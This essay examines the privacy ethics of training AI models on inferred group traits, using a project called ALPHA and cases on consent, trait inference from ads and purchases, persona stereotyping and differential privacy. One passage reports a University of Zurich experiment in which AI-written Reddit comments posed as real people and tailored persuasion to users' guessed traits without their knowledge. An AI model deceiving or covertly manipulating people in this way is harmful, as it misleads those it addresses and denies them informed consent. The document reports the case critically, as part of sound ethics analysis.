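In 2018, Noah Apthorpe and colleagues applied the same approach to smart home devices, asking 1,731 American adults about 3,840 data flows. Respondents were generally more accepting of a flow if the device's owner had consented, and less accepting if the recipient would use the information for advertising or keep it indefinitely.

Gajavalli and colleagues instead asked 400 students about 14 possible harms for six types of data, in a situation where AI inferred personal data to predict who would drop out of a course or whom to hire. Students expected demographic data to lead to stereotyping and discrimination, but were much less likely to consider it private. That result bears directly on ALPHA, whose ethics statement cited the absence of names and contact details as reassurance. Women, older students and non-white students worried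 more overall, so a survey that reports only the average would understate the concern in these groups.

None of these surveys covered training a model on data about ad audiences, but one that did would be cheap. Combining four recipients (a university, a software company, a political campaign and the public), three types of information (audience percentages, inferred interests and inferred opinions) and five conditions would give 60 flows. If each person judged 20 of them, 300 people would provide 100 answers per flow, enough to estimate the share who accept it to within about 10 percentage points. Getting the same precision for each of the 12 adult groups in ALPHA's data would take 3,600 people. Respondents would need a plain description of the use, such as a company training a chatbot to answer as a woman their age.

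### Mistakes to avoid

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu examined nine studies that apply contextual integrity to language models. Seven described flows with all five parameters, but none identified norms properly or carried out the final evaluation. Their criticisms suggest what a reviewer of a project like ALPHA should watch for.

- Taking the law or a platform's terms for the norm. It may be legal to photograph a stranger on a train and still violate her privacy. If Meta's terms allowed ALPHA's use, that would answer a different question.
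- Taking a survey majority for the norm. Most people might oppose a flow that serves an important purpose, or approve one that hurts a minority. Shvartzshnaider, who led the 2016 survey, now describes such results as a starting point.
- Sorting data into public and private. This returns the reviewer to the idea that the theory was meant to replace.
- Leaving a parameter out or describing it vaguely. "Researchers used Meta's data" omits the subject and the conditions, and hides the fact that some of the researchers work for a company that sells marketing software.
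- Treating a task as the context. "Improving a model" is a task. Political debate and commerce are contexts, with purposes that a flow can help or damage.
- Stopping at the breach. A reviewer who skips the final evaluation will reject useful new practices along with harmful ones.

When reviewers ask a language model whether a data flow is appropriate, its answer can change with the wording of the question or the order of the options. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu recommend asking each question in several forms and accepting an answer only if the model gives it for most of them.

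## Deciding whether consent is needed and whether it can be obtained

People can make an unexpected use of their information acceptable by agreeing to it, as when a patient lets her doctor write to her employer. So if a project departs from the norms under which its data was produced, the assessor has to ask whether the people in the data should have a say, and whether anyone could get a meaningful answer from them.

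### What makes consent valid

In research ethics, consent is valid if a person has the relevant information, understands it, is free to refuse, and agrees to a specific use. The US rules for federally funded research contain a version of each condition. Researchers must tell people what a reasonable person would want to know, in language they can understand. They must also explain the study's purpose and allow enough time to decide. Anyone may refuse or drop out without penalty.

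Accepting a platform's terms meets almost none of these conditions. Suppose a woman joined Facebook in 2015 and later saw some of the ads in ALPHA's data. She could not have learned from the terms that researchers at another company would treat the ads shown to her age group as evidence of that group's tastes, because nobody had planned this yet. She probably did not read the terms anyway. In a 2023 Pew survey, 56% of Americans said they frequently accept privacy policies without reading them. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked students to sign up for an invented social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed the clause.

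She was free to stay off Facebook, but she could not keep her account and refuse only this use of her data. Her consent was also not specific, because a single click covered everything Meta might do. Such consent may be enough for the ordinary running of a service, since people who join Facebook expect ads, but it is a poor basis for research that neither she nor Meta had in mind. European data protection law sets its own conditions for consent. US rules on research with children normally require a parent's permission, and ALPHA's records include users aged 13 to 17.

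### The Common Rule as a series of questions

The Common Rule is the main set of US regulations on research with people. It dates from 1991, and federal agencies revised it substantially in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). It covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates. Ethics committees called institutional review boards decide whether a study may go ahead. A company that pays for its own research is usually outside the rule, though many universities also review privately funded studies.

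Suppose a streaming service gives a federally funded lab the names and viewing histories of 50,000 subscribers, and the lab wants to infer what each age group values. Under the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the lab would work through four questions.

1. Is there a human subject? A human subject is a living person from whom researchers obtain information by interacting or intervening, or whose identifiable private information they obtain, use, analyze or generate. Changing someone's news feed for a study is an intervention. The streaming lab does not contact or influence anyone, so the answer depends on its records.
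2. Are the records identifiable and private? They are private if people could reasonably expect that nobody was observing them, or if they gave the information for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to become public. They are identifiable if the researchers can readily find out who the people are. Named viewing histories meet both tests. The service could instead replace the names with codes and agree never to give the lab the key. Under guidance from the federal Office for Human Research Protections, OHRP (2018), the lab would then generally have no human subjects.
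3. Does an exemption apply? Researchers may reuse identifiable private information without consent if it is publicly available. They may also do so if they record it without identifiers, contact nobody and do not re-identify anyone. The streaming lab could qualify by leaving the names out of its own files.
4. Can the board waive consent? The lab would need this only if it had to keep the names, perhaps to match subscribers with voter records. The board would have to find that the risk is no greater than in daily life and that the waiver would not harm the subscribers' rights or welfare. It would also have to find that the lab could not practicably do the study without the waiver, or with records that do not identify anyone.

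If a researcher asks people for general permission to store and reuse their data, a board cannot waive consent for those who refuse. This gives labs an odd incentive not to ask, because a lab that never asks can still apply for a waiver covering everyone.

ALPHA's data would be excluded from this process at the first step, because group percentages do not identify anyone and the study therefore has no human subjects. No board would have to consider whether the risks are reasonable or whether a survey would work as well. The figures for teenagers would be excluded at the same step.

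This is reasonable, because the rule protects people from what researchers might do to them or reveal about them, and nobody wants economists to seek approval before using census tables. But the process ends before anyone considers what the researchers will infer about a group. The Congressional Research Service asks whether the rule adequately protects people whose identifiable information researchers use to develop AI. It also reports concerns that AI makes supposedly anonymous records easier to re-identify. Even with stronger protection on both points, the rule still wouldn't cover group percentages.

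Full review would also miss much of the risk because, under the HHS text, boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research," such as effects on public policy. One justification is that board members can judge a study's procedures but cannot easily predict its influence on society. The restriction also stops them from blocking research because they dislike its likely conclusions. For example, few people would want a campus committee to block a study because it might find that a welfare program does not work and lead Congress to cut the program.

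With models trained on inferred values, however, most of the danger comes from applying the results, such as in political advertising. A board could still count risks that the study itself creates, such as people recognizing a neighbor in published records. If the research plan includes releasing the model, the board could reasonably count the release too, but the text does not settle this. An assessor should therefore not treat a board's approval, or its decision that a project needs no review, as a judgment that the finished model is safe.

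### Four cases that went wrong

Starting in 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from about 200 members of the Havasupai, a tribe in the Grand Canyon with a high rate of diabetes. The members understood the research to be about diabetes, although the consent form referred more broadly to behavioral and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. The migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins.

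A member learned of the other studies at a doctoral student's presentation in 2003. The university settled the resulting lawsuits in 2010, paying $700,000 to 41 members and returning the remaining samples. Donors who signed the broadly worded form had not meaningfully consented to studies they had no reason to expect. Removing their names would not have prevented all of the harm, because some of it came from claims about the tribe as a whole. This makes the case the closest of the four to ALPHA, even though blood samples are far more personal than ad percentages.

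For a week in January 2012, Facebook's emotional contagion experiment reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether this would change the emotional tone of what they wrote. It did, but only slightly. In their 2014 paper, the researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. But Facebook didn't add research to the uses listed in that policy until May 2012, four months after the experiment.

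Two of the authors had worked on the study at Cornell University. Cornell's ethics board decided it did not have to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. A federally funded lab that changed people's feeds would have needed their consent or a waiver. Because the work was divided between a company and a university, no ethics board reviewed the whole experiment. Projects that use companies' behavioral data are often divided the same way.

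In 2016, researchers in Denmark published data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including usernames, locations and answers to questions about sex and drugs. They argued that the information was already public. But the users had shown it to people looking for a date, and the release let anyone who knew a colleague's username search for that person. The repository hosting the data removed it after OkCupid complained. The Common Rule's exemption for publicly available information might have covered the study, so an exemption does not show that a release is harmless.

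The fourth case involved an AI system that inferred people's traits. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on Reddit between November 2024 and March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). They chose r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder counted 1,783 AI-written comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as people such as a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The team later had the AI tailor its replies to each user's guessed age, race, gender, politics and location, without new ethics approval, according to *We can’t tell if we're being persuaded by a person or a program* (Alpert and Adams, 2025).

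The researchers told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university called the risks minimal and the insights important. In 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, a spokesperson said the university's ethics committee had earlier described the project as exceptionally challenging and recommended changes, but that its decisions were not legally binding. After the protests, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. SWI swissinfo.ch reported that the committee now plans to review studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments on them.

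Samia Hurst, a Geneva bioethicist, told Horizons that participants have to know about potential risks even when those risks are low. Although telling each user might have ruined the experiment, the team could have asked the moderators, who had worked with other researchers. The moderators would probably have refused, but a likely refusal does not make it impracticable to ask.

One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to give researchers data but objected to the manipulation of its members. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone. Like OpenAI's research, ALPHA did not change what anyone saw.

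People may object to being studied even when researchers don't manipulate them. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper based on public Reddit posts. Its authors retracted the paper after extensive complaints and apologized for the distress to the community. They had obtained ethical approval, which is unusual in this field. Only 13.9% of the Reddit-data studies in a 2021 review mentioned an ethics board or a similar body.

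### What people say when researchers ask

Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed Twitter users in 2016 about academic research on their posts. *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018) reports the answers of 268 people with public accounts. About 61% had not known that researchers use tweets, and 65% thought researchers should not be able to use them without permission. Yet only 29% would opt out of all such research if they could. If a university researcher asked to use one of their tweets, 53% would agree, 14% would refuse, and the rest said it would depend.

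Their answers varied widely with the details of the study.

| How researchers would use a respondent's tweet | Somewhat or very uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| Only a computer program analyzes it | 17% |
| They analyze it along with millions of others | 21% |
| They analyze it along with a few dozen others | 47% |
| They also analyze the user's public profile, such as location | 55% |
| They do not inform the user at all | 67% |

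The survey offers some support to both sides. Few respondents worried about researchers analyzing data in bulk and by computer, as ALPHA's did, but most worried about researchers not informing people, and ALPHA's informed nobody. The respondents were a small group of paid online workers, nearly all in the United States. They were asked about academic studies of tweets, not about AI models trained to express their group's values.

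A larger survey, *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (Berke, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), also measured what people did. The researchers asked 6,325 US Amazon customers to share about five years of their purchase records, and 79.4% agreed. Only 5.2% said they would not share the records for any amount of money. When asked who should be able to use such data, 58% approved of use by researchers, but half opposed the Census Bureau using it to supplement its surveys. About 47% thought companies should not sell the data at all, and nearly as many would allow sales if consumers received part of the profit.

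These people had joined paid survey sites and passed a preliminary survey that asked whether they were interested, so the general public would probably agree less often. Even so, the result undermines the claim that nobody would share such personal records if asked. It also shows that people care who uses their data, so someone who trusts a university with her purchase records may not want a software company to have them.

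### The defense of using data without consent

One argument for using data without consent is that the risk to each person is low. Nobody can look up an individual Facebook user in ALPHA's percentages, and removing one user's data would barely change them. Research on large sets of records can also benefit people who would never have volunteered. For example, public health agencies track outbreaks without asking every patient for consent, and the Common Rule does not count this as research.

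The best reason not to require consent is that people who consent may differ from everyone else. When a Canadian stroke registry required patients' consent, it enrolled 39% of eligible patients in its first phase and 51% in its second. Jack Tu and colleagues reported in 2004 that 6.9% of the enrolled patients died in the hospital, compared with 21.7% of those not enrolled. The sickest patients often could not consent, or died or left before anyone could ask them. A hospital that relied only on the consenting patients would have badly underestimated how dangerous strokes are.

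A project that infers values could have the same problem if people with unpopular opinions opt out more often. Suppose a group has 1,000 members and 600 of them, or 60%, favor a policy. A fifth of the members opt out, and only 40% of those 200 people, or 80, are in favor. Among the 800 who remain, 520 are in favor, so the estimate rises to

(600 − 80) / (1,000 − 200) = 520 / 800 = 65%.

When people opt out, the model's picture of their group becomes less like them. A developer can avoid false precision by reporting how many people opted out. Suppose 200 people in a group of 1,000 opt out, and 520 of the remaining 800 support a policy. If nothing is known about the 200, support in the whole group could be anywhere from 52%, if all of them oppose the policy, to 72%, if all of them support it.

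This defense depends on how valuable the research is. The stroke registry could help hospitals treat a deadly illness, and no survey could replace it. ALPHA's gains on opinion surveys were mostly a point or two, and its researchers could have asked people instead. The people who bear the low risk can also be different from those who benefit, since a company may profit from a model while the group it describes gets nothing.

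### How the people who agree reveal those who don't

Requiring consent would not fully protect the people who refuse. In a 2014 essay, Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum described a "tyranny of the minority," in which the few people who disclose information reveal things about everyone who resembles them. Target, for instance, could learn from customers on its baby registry which purchases go with pregnancy, then look for the same pattern among women who had not told it they were pregnant. Barocas and Nissenbaum also cite research in which Alan Mislove and colleagues inferred some traits of Facebook users with high accuracy when only 20% had disclosed them.

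Purchase records give the same result. Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, trained simple models on four-fifths of 4,248 consenting Amazon customers and tested them on the rest. The model for identifying women would rank a randomly chosen woman in the test group above a randomly chosen man about 91% of the time. The equivalent figure for diabetes was 61%, rising to 82% when the researchers used only people who lived alone and did not share their account. A retailer could apply such a model to any customer's purchases, with or without consent.

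In the example of the 1,000 members, suppose that only one opponent of the policy withdraws, instead of 200 people. The estimate becomes 600 / 999, or 60.06%. Her refusal keeps her record from the researchers, which matters if the record is detailed, but the model will describe her group just as it did before, and a user may still rely on it to guess what she thinks.

A person's consent matters even if her records rarely change the result. A single vote rarely changes an election, but officials still may not cast it for the voter. Consent can give researchers permission to use the records of the people who agree, but not to draw conclusions about everyone else. A project with a consent rate of 80% still has to justify its claims about the other 20% and about people it never asked.

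### Broad consent, dynamic consent and the Amazon purchases

Researchers often do not know how they or others will reuse data. The 2017 revision of the Common Rule added broad consent, in which people agree once to a described range of future studies using identifiable information. The researchers must describe the types of research, the data, the institutions that may receive it and how long they may keep it, which can be indefinitely. Researchers who will not provide details of each study must also warn people that they might have refused some studies had they known about them.

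Broad consent takes little effort to obtain and leaves the data usable for questions nobody has thought of yet. But a phrase as vague as "research on behavior" may cover both a study of holiday shopping and a model that imitates older Catholics. The HHS text therefore requires enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the type of research the team goes on to do. A developer who wants to infer a group's values, or train a model on them, should name each of these uses in the consent form.

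Dynamic consent, developed mainly for medical research, lets people make such choices one at a time. Participants use a website or app to see proposed studies, accept or refuse each one, and change their minds later. Their consent is more specific, and they can decide on uses that did not exist when they joined. But people may tire of the requests and stop answering, and the researchers then have to decide whether to treat silence as consent. The researchers must also keep a way to contact each person, so the data cannot be completely anonymous. Withdrawing can keep a person's records out of later studies, but the records will still influence any model already trained on them unless its developer retrains or alters it.

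The collection of the Amazon records is an example of careful consent. Berke, Calacci and colleagues (2024), in *Open e-commerce 1.0, five years of crowdsourced U.S. Amazon purchase histories*, published about 1.85 million purchases from 5,027 people. Participants downloaded their order histories to their own computers, where the team's software kept only seven fields, such as the date, price and product. Nothing left the computer until they clicked to agree. They received $1.50 for the survey whether or not they shared the records. The researchers warned them that the data might become public and that someone who knew a few of their purchases might identify them.

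The team also tested what made people agree to share, by showing half the participants every row they would share and the other half only the column names, and by offering some participants a bonus. Seeing the data raised the odds of sharing by about 45%. Of those who saw their data and were offered 20 cents, 83.4% agreed, about the same as the 83.0% who agreed for 50 cents without seeing it. The researchers capped the bonus at 50 cents to avoid pressuring poorer participants, and found no evidence that the money influenced them more than others. Showing people their data therefore made their consent better informed without reducing participation.

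The sample still underrepresented older people. Those aged 65 and over made up 3% of the contributors but 22% of American adults. People aged 55 and over were already scarce on the recruitment sites, and those who reached the final request were not significantly less likely to share than middle-aged participants, so consent was not the main cause. A developer could close much of this gap by recruiting older people elsewhere while still requiring consent.

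The consent was also less specific than the procedure suggests. Contributors agreed that their records might be published, and other studies could then use the records for purposes the contributors never considered individually. *Evaluating Amazon effects and the limited impact of COVID-19* used them to study shopping during the pandemic, while the 2025 study used them to infer race and diabetes, to warn of the danger of such inferences. A company could try the same inferences for marketing. About three in ten contributors shared an account, and the survey asked whether anyone in the household or on the account smoked or had diabetes. A contributor could therefore disclose facts about a partner who had not consented.

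ALPHA's researchers could not have used any of these procedures on the audience figures, because Meta does not publish the names of the people counted in them. Only Meta could have asked its users for consent. But the researchers could have recruited volunteers and asked for their ad records, so their choice of data made consent unobtainable.

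## Estimating the harm of inferring traits of people and groups

Inferences about people can harm them even when the data contains no names or contact details. This matters for consent because researchers who cannot ask for it often argue that they don't need it, since their work harms nobody. An inference can expose a private trait of one person, misdescribe people by giving them the views of their group, or help someone target or exclude a group. Making inferences more accurate reduces the second harm but increases the first, so a more accurate model is not always safer.

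### Guessing private traits from ads, purchases and browsing

In 2013, Michal Kosinski and colleagues predicted the traits of about 58,000 volunteers from their Facebook likes. Given a random man and a random woman, their model correctly distinguished them 93% of the time. It did so 85% of the time for a Democrat and a Republican, and 73% for a smoker and a non-smoker. Researchers needed data from many people with known traits to build such a model. A general-purpose language model can infer traits from ads alone, without that training.

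In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) tested this on 891 Australian volunteers. A browser plugin recorded 435,314 ads that Facebook showed them between 2021 and 2023, and they answered a questionnaire about themselves. The researchers gave the ads to Gemini 2.0 Flash, an inexpensive Google model, which described each ad in words, guessed six traits from each visit to Facebook, and then used its notes on all the visits to make a final guess about each person. It had no data on likes, posts or clicks.

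The table gives the percentage of correct guesses. The comparison with the volunteers' most common answer is based on the study's breakdown of participants.

| Trait | Model, all of a person's ads | Random guesses in census proportions | Always guessing the volunteers' most common answer | Six people, ads from one visit | Same model, ads from one visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74.9 | 49.9 | 63.5 | 73.7 | 60 |
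| Age (7 groups) | 41.2 | 14.9 | 20.8 | 21.8 | 30 |
| Income (12 brackets) | 9.1 | 8.3 | 16.5 | 8.5 | 6 |
| Education | 44.9 | 26.6 | 42.0 | 33.7 | 47 |
| Employment | 62.0 | 46.9 | 56.7 | 37.8 | 51 |
| Preferred party | 39.9 | 19.9 | 37.1 | 25.0 | 32 |

The model did much better than guesses based on the census (or, for party, an election survey) for every trait except income. But the volunteers were unlike other Australians. About three-quarters had a degree, and only 28 of the 891 preferred the Liberal–National Coalition, one of the country's two main political sides. Someone who guessed "Labor" for everyone would have been right nearly as often as the model. A stranger would not know the volunteers' makeup, so the census is a fair baseline for what he could learn from the ads. Still, the ads revealed a lot about age and gender and fairly little about party.

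Many wrong guesses about age were close. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues report that the model placed 81% of people in the right age group or one next to it. Guessing the same age group for everyone would do so for at most 48%.

The comparison with people used 100 single visits and finer categories for education and employment, so its results can't be compared with those for whole histories. The human judges were better than Gemini 2.0 Flash at guessing gender and worse at guessing age, education, employment and party. GPT-5, a stronger model, matched the judges on gender, at 76%, and was no better than they were on party.

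The low cost of these inferences may affect the harm more than their accuracy does. The models inferred traits from ads 52 times faster than the human judges, at less than a two-hundredth of the price. Few people would pay someone to study a stranger's ads, but ad blockers and coupon finders can already read the ads on a page. The owner of one could use a model to profile all its users without Facebook noticing. It is also harder for people to avoid ads than to avoid posting about themselves.

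Purchases can reveal more sensitive traits. Berke and colleagues trained models on Amazon purchase histories to predict smoking, race and age, as well as gender and diabetes. Given a random customer with a trait and another without it, the models could pick the one with the trait 73% of the time for smoking, 81% for being Black and 87% for being 55 or over. Some clues were obvious, such as containers for used needles (diabetes) and rolling papers (marijuana), but others were not, such as pickles, whose buyers were more likely to be white. Predictions of race, older age and diabetes were still improving when the researchers ran out of product categories to add, so a large retailer could probably do better.

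Unlike those two studies, *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours* (Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues, 2017) tried to predict people's values. It used a month of web or phone data from 7,633 consenting Americans, who also completed a questionnaire on five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The models were built to distinguish people who scored high on a concern from those who scored low. On the same kind of measure, where guessing gives 50%, they achieved between 58% for fairness and 67% for purity, compared with 90% for gender. Results were around 60% for a second questionnaire, on values such as security and tradition.

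These models are old, and their data showed which websites people visited but not which pages. A current model with complete records might do better. Even so, the best direct test discussed here of inferring a person's values from everyday behavior found only a weak signal. That result and the failure to guess income support Engelmann and Nissenbaum's doubt that AI can infer everything from everything.

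A wrong guess can hurt someone as much as a correct one. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warns that when employers or governments classify people by a sensitive trait, the people they misclassify also face discrimination. Suppose 120 of 1,000 customers have diabetes, and a retailer's model flags 70% of them (84 people) and 20% of everyone else (176 people). If an insurer raised prices for everyone flagged, about two-thirds of those paying more would not have diabetes.

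### Giving people the views of their group

Suppose that 70% of a segment of one million people hold a view. A model that gives the segment that view misdescribes 300,000 people. Better data would not help, since the model is already right about the majority. It could instead answer yes 70% of the time at random. Its answers would then match the group overall, but it would be wrong about more individuals:

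0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, or 420,000 people.

If 70% of a segment hold a view and 30% do not, reporting that split is the only answer that misdescribes nobody. Assigning everyone the same answer misdescribes even more people when a question has many possible answers. If the most common answer on a ten-point scale has 25% support in a segment of one million, a model that assigns it to everyone is wrong about 750,000 people.

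Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, trained models to predict the values of demographic groups. They used survey answers from 2,012 people in Singapore and defined 98 groups by sex, age, ethnicity and religion. A model had to name each group's most common answer to each of 214 questions. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, was right 57.4% of the time. Seven smaller models averaged 45% and gained 17.4 percentage points from fine-tuning when tested on combinations of traits not in their training.

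Training did not benefit every group equally. Before training, the small models answered correctly about 49% of the time for Chinese Singaporeans aged 25 to 34 and 38% for Malays aged 35 to 44. Training raised these figures to 68% and 57%, so the gap stayed about the same. Across all groups, the gap between the best and worst served narrowed when measured by the share of exact answers but widened when measured by the size of the errors. Training also made models less likely to refuse questions about topics such as homosexuality and domestic violence, so a model may state a group's supposed view where it would previously have declined to answer.

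Tan and colleagues acknowledge that training on each group's most common answer may silence minorities within the group. Their accuracy figures cannot measure this, because a model that scored 100% would still leave out everyone who gave a different answer.

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) told seven models the age, education, occupation and similar details of each of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents, then asked the models to answer 55 of the survey's questions. For five of the seven, these profiles brought the answers closer to the respondents' own. GPT-5.1's correlation with the respondents' answers, for example, rose from 0.58 to 0.61.

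The profiles also pulled people's answers toward those typical of their group. The researchers counted how many people received answers closer to their group's typical answers than their own were. When they replaced a person's answers with those of another group member, the replacements were closer about half the time. The five models' answers were closer for 55% to 83% of people, including 81% for GPT-5.1. Shuffling the group labels showed that this was not chance.

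Some of this pull is sensible guessing. If a model knows only a woman's age, education and region, the guess with the smallest average error is near the middle of her group. The harm begins when a product presents that guess as her opinion or acts on it without asking her.

When the models were given a conversation with the person instead of a profile, the average share fell from 66% to 44%, and GPT-5.1's fell to 32%. Most of these conversations were simulated, but three of four models showed a similar change on 80 real conversations from PRISM. But GPT-5.1's correlation with people's own answers also fell, to between 0.54 and 0.57. Its answers moved away from the group without getting closer to the person, so a low stereotyping score does not prove that a model predicts individuals' answers accurately.

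In a preliminary test, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 statements of values from the survey as well as the profile. The share of people it pulled toward their group rose from 81% to 93%. This suggests that developers could make stereotyping worse by adding a group's inferred values to a demographic label.

### Helping others target or exclude a group

ALPHA's models learned to rewrite an ad for a chosen group and to turn a less successful ad into a more successful one. The same ability can help a shop sell shoes or a political campaign frighten older voters. Tan and colleagues warn that someone could use their own method for targeted propaganda or to fake support within a community. Such uses can occur without researchers intending them. *Embedding Privacy in Computational Social Science and Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) points out that others can take data that researchers collected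 and build their own intrusive models.

The same ability can exclude people. Facebook's software analyzes an ad's text and images when it decides whom to show it to, as Ali and colleagues demonstrated with their invisible pictures. A tool that rewrites a job ad to do well with young men may therefore also keep it from women and older people, even if the employer selects no audience. In 2022, Meta stopped letting advertisers target people by categories such as political beliefs, religious practices and sexual orientation. A model that can predict which wording reaches which people could undo part of that protection.

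Ad delivery already puts some vulnerable people at risk. In the earlier version of the Australian study, Chen and colleagues adjusted for volunteers' other traits and found that those looking for work saw gambling ads at 2.9 times the rate of full-time workers. Those who had not finished secondary school saw them at 2.5 times the rate of those with a bachelor's degree. Only 34 volunteers were looking for work, so the first ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. The researchers could not tell whether advertisers, Facebook's software or the users' own behavior caused these differences. They found no sign that Facebook systematically kept education and career ads from any group.

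A model trained on such records with ALPHA's method would treat gambling as an interest of unemployed people and learn to write gambling ads for them.

Nobody has shown how large this third harm is. ALPHA's training rewarded ads with wider delivery or bigger budgets, neither of which proves that an ad changed anyone's mind. To measure the harm, researchers would need to randomly assign people to see either the original or the rewritten message and compare their responses. Even a small effect could matter. If a rewritten message won over two more people in every thousand, a campaign that reached a million voters would gain 2,000 votes, enough to decide a close local election.

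### Whether aggregate data can be harmless

Someone who already has a list of the ads a person saw can use a table of group percentages to interpret it. This weakens a common defense of projects like ALPHA, that aggregate data cannot harm anyone because they describe no individual.

Suppose men and women are equally numerous and an ad's audience was 60% female. A woman was then 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely as a man to see it. If a person saw ten such ads, and each was independent evidence, the odds that the person is a woman are

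1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1, or about 98%.

Real ads are not independent, and some are evidence for the opposite conclusion, so the result would be less certain. Gemini inferred gender correctly 75% of the time from the ads' content alone. But the calculation needs only group percentages and one person's ads. ALPHA's models learned to predict an ad's audience, which an extension's owner would need in addition to the person's ads.

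Totals can also expose someone directly. If an employer reports that 10 of 50 staff have a disability, and then that 9 of 49 do after one person leaves, anyone who knows who left can work out that she has a disability. Meta's percentages cover larger audiences, which makes this harder, but ALPHA set no minimum audience size.

Misdescribing or targeting a group doesn't require identifying anyone in it, so removing names does not prevent the harm, as in the Havasupai case.

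### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy is the standard mathematical protection against exposing someone through published totals. It requires whoever publishes a result to add random noise, so that the result would be almost as likely without any one person's data. Benthall and Cummings (2024), in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, give the usual definition. A procedure M is differentially private if, for any two databases X and X′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

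Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure, often zero. With δ at zero and ε at 0.1, one person's record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. The limit rises to 2.7 times when ε is 1 and nearly 3,000 times when ε is 8. Early theorists suggested values like 0.1, but organizations now tend to choose between 1 and 8 because smaller values require more noise, which makes results less accurate. Apple was criticized when people suspected it of using an ε of 42.

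The protection barely affects what anyone learns about a large group. In the segment of one million, 700,000 people hold the view. One person's record can change that count by at most 1, so for ε = 1 the publisher can add Laplace noise with a scale of 1. The noise will exceed 10 in either direction less than once in 20,000 draws. The published count might be 700,002, and the share would still be 70.0%. A model can attribute the view to the whole segment as confidently as before, which still misdescribes 300,000 people.

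Differential privacy is designed to allow inferences about groups, even when they affect individual members. Cynthia Dwork, one of its inventors, uses the example of a smoker whose insurer raises his premium after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. The study affected him, but its conclusion would have been the same without his data. Differential privacy protects him from the consequences of taking part, but not from the consequences of what researchers learn about smokers.

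Whom differential privacy protects also depends on what counts as a record. Each record in ALPHA's training data is an ad, so training its models with differential privacy in the usual way would hide the influence of a single ad but give no privacy guarantee to the people who saw it. Only Meta could protect them, by adding noise before it publishes the audience figures. But one user may appear in the figures for thousands of ads, and the privacy losses add up. Under the simplest rule for combining them, 5,000 ads at ε = 0.01 each give a total ε of 50, which is almost no protection.

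Benthall and Cummings note that the definition of differential privacy gives no guidance on how to choose ε or whether to release the data at all. A project can satisfy the definition and still use the data in a way that no one in the group would accept.

### Group privacy and predictive privacy

Several philosophers and legal scholars argue that a group can have an interest in privacy beyond its members' individual interests, and that differential privacy leaves this out. Luciano Floridi compares most people online to sardines. A fishing boat goes after the shoal, not any particular fish, so protecting fish one at a time does not save them. Linnet Taylor has studied anonymous phone records from poorer countries, which can show where a population is moving. In a conflict, an armed group could use that information without knowing any names. Brent Mittelstadt is concerned with groups that algorithms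 create, such as people who share an odd mix of shopping habits. Members don't know the group exists, so they can't organize or object to what a company infers about them.

A right for groups also raises problems. Some groups, such as women aged 25 to 34 in Ohio, have no leaders to exercise it and no shared view on what others may learn about them. Leaders of other groups might use the right to suppress an accurate but embarrassing finding, perhaps against the wishes of members who want it known.

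The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff avoids some of these difficulties by starting with the person a prediction is about. According to *RAPID* (2026), a paper on measuring disclosure risk, he holds that estimating sensitive information about a person against her will violates her predictive privacy if the estimate leads to treatment that affects her well-being or freedom. This applies even if the estimate is wrong or the model was not trained on her data. *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (2023) describes a case from 2009 in which researchers inferred Facebook users' sexual orientation from their networks of friends, which could expose someone who had chosen not to disclose it.

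One reply is that all social statistics support inferences about people who never agreed to them. An insurer can use a life expectancy table to infer something about every man and woman. *RAPID* accepts that publishers could end such inferences completely only by destroying every meaningful relationship in their data. Without statistics, women could not show that employers underpay them, and doctors could not discover which patients a drug endangers. A rule against all unwelcome inferences about groups would do more harm than ALPHA has.

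Mühlhoff's condition about treatment helps distinguish reporting a group's views from using them to make decisions about an individual. When a newspaper reports that 70% of older women in Ohio support a policy, it treats none of them differently. If a bank asks a model what a 70-year-old applicant from Ohio probably believes and bases its lending decision on the answer, it violates her predictive privacy, even if the model gives the same 70% figure.

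But the condition does not fully cover a chatbot that misrepresents a group to the public without making a decision about a particular person. An assessor can then ask whether people can see and challenge the claim about the group. People can see and challenge the claims in a published poll, but when a model imitates an older woman from Ohio, its users can't tell whether a response reflects a finding or a stereotype.

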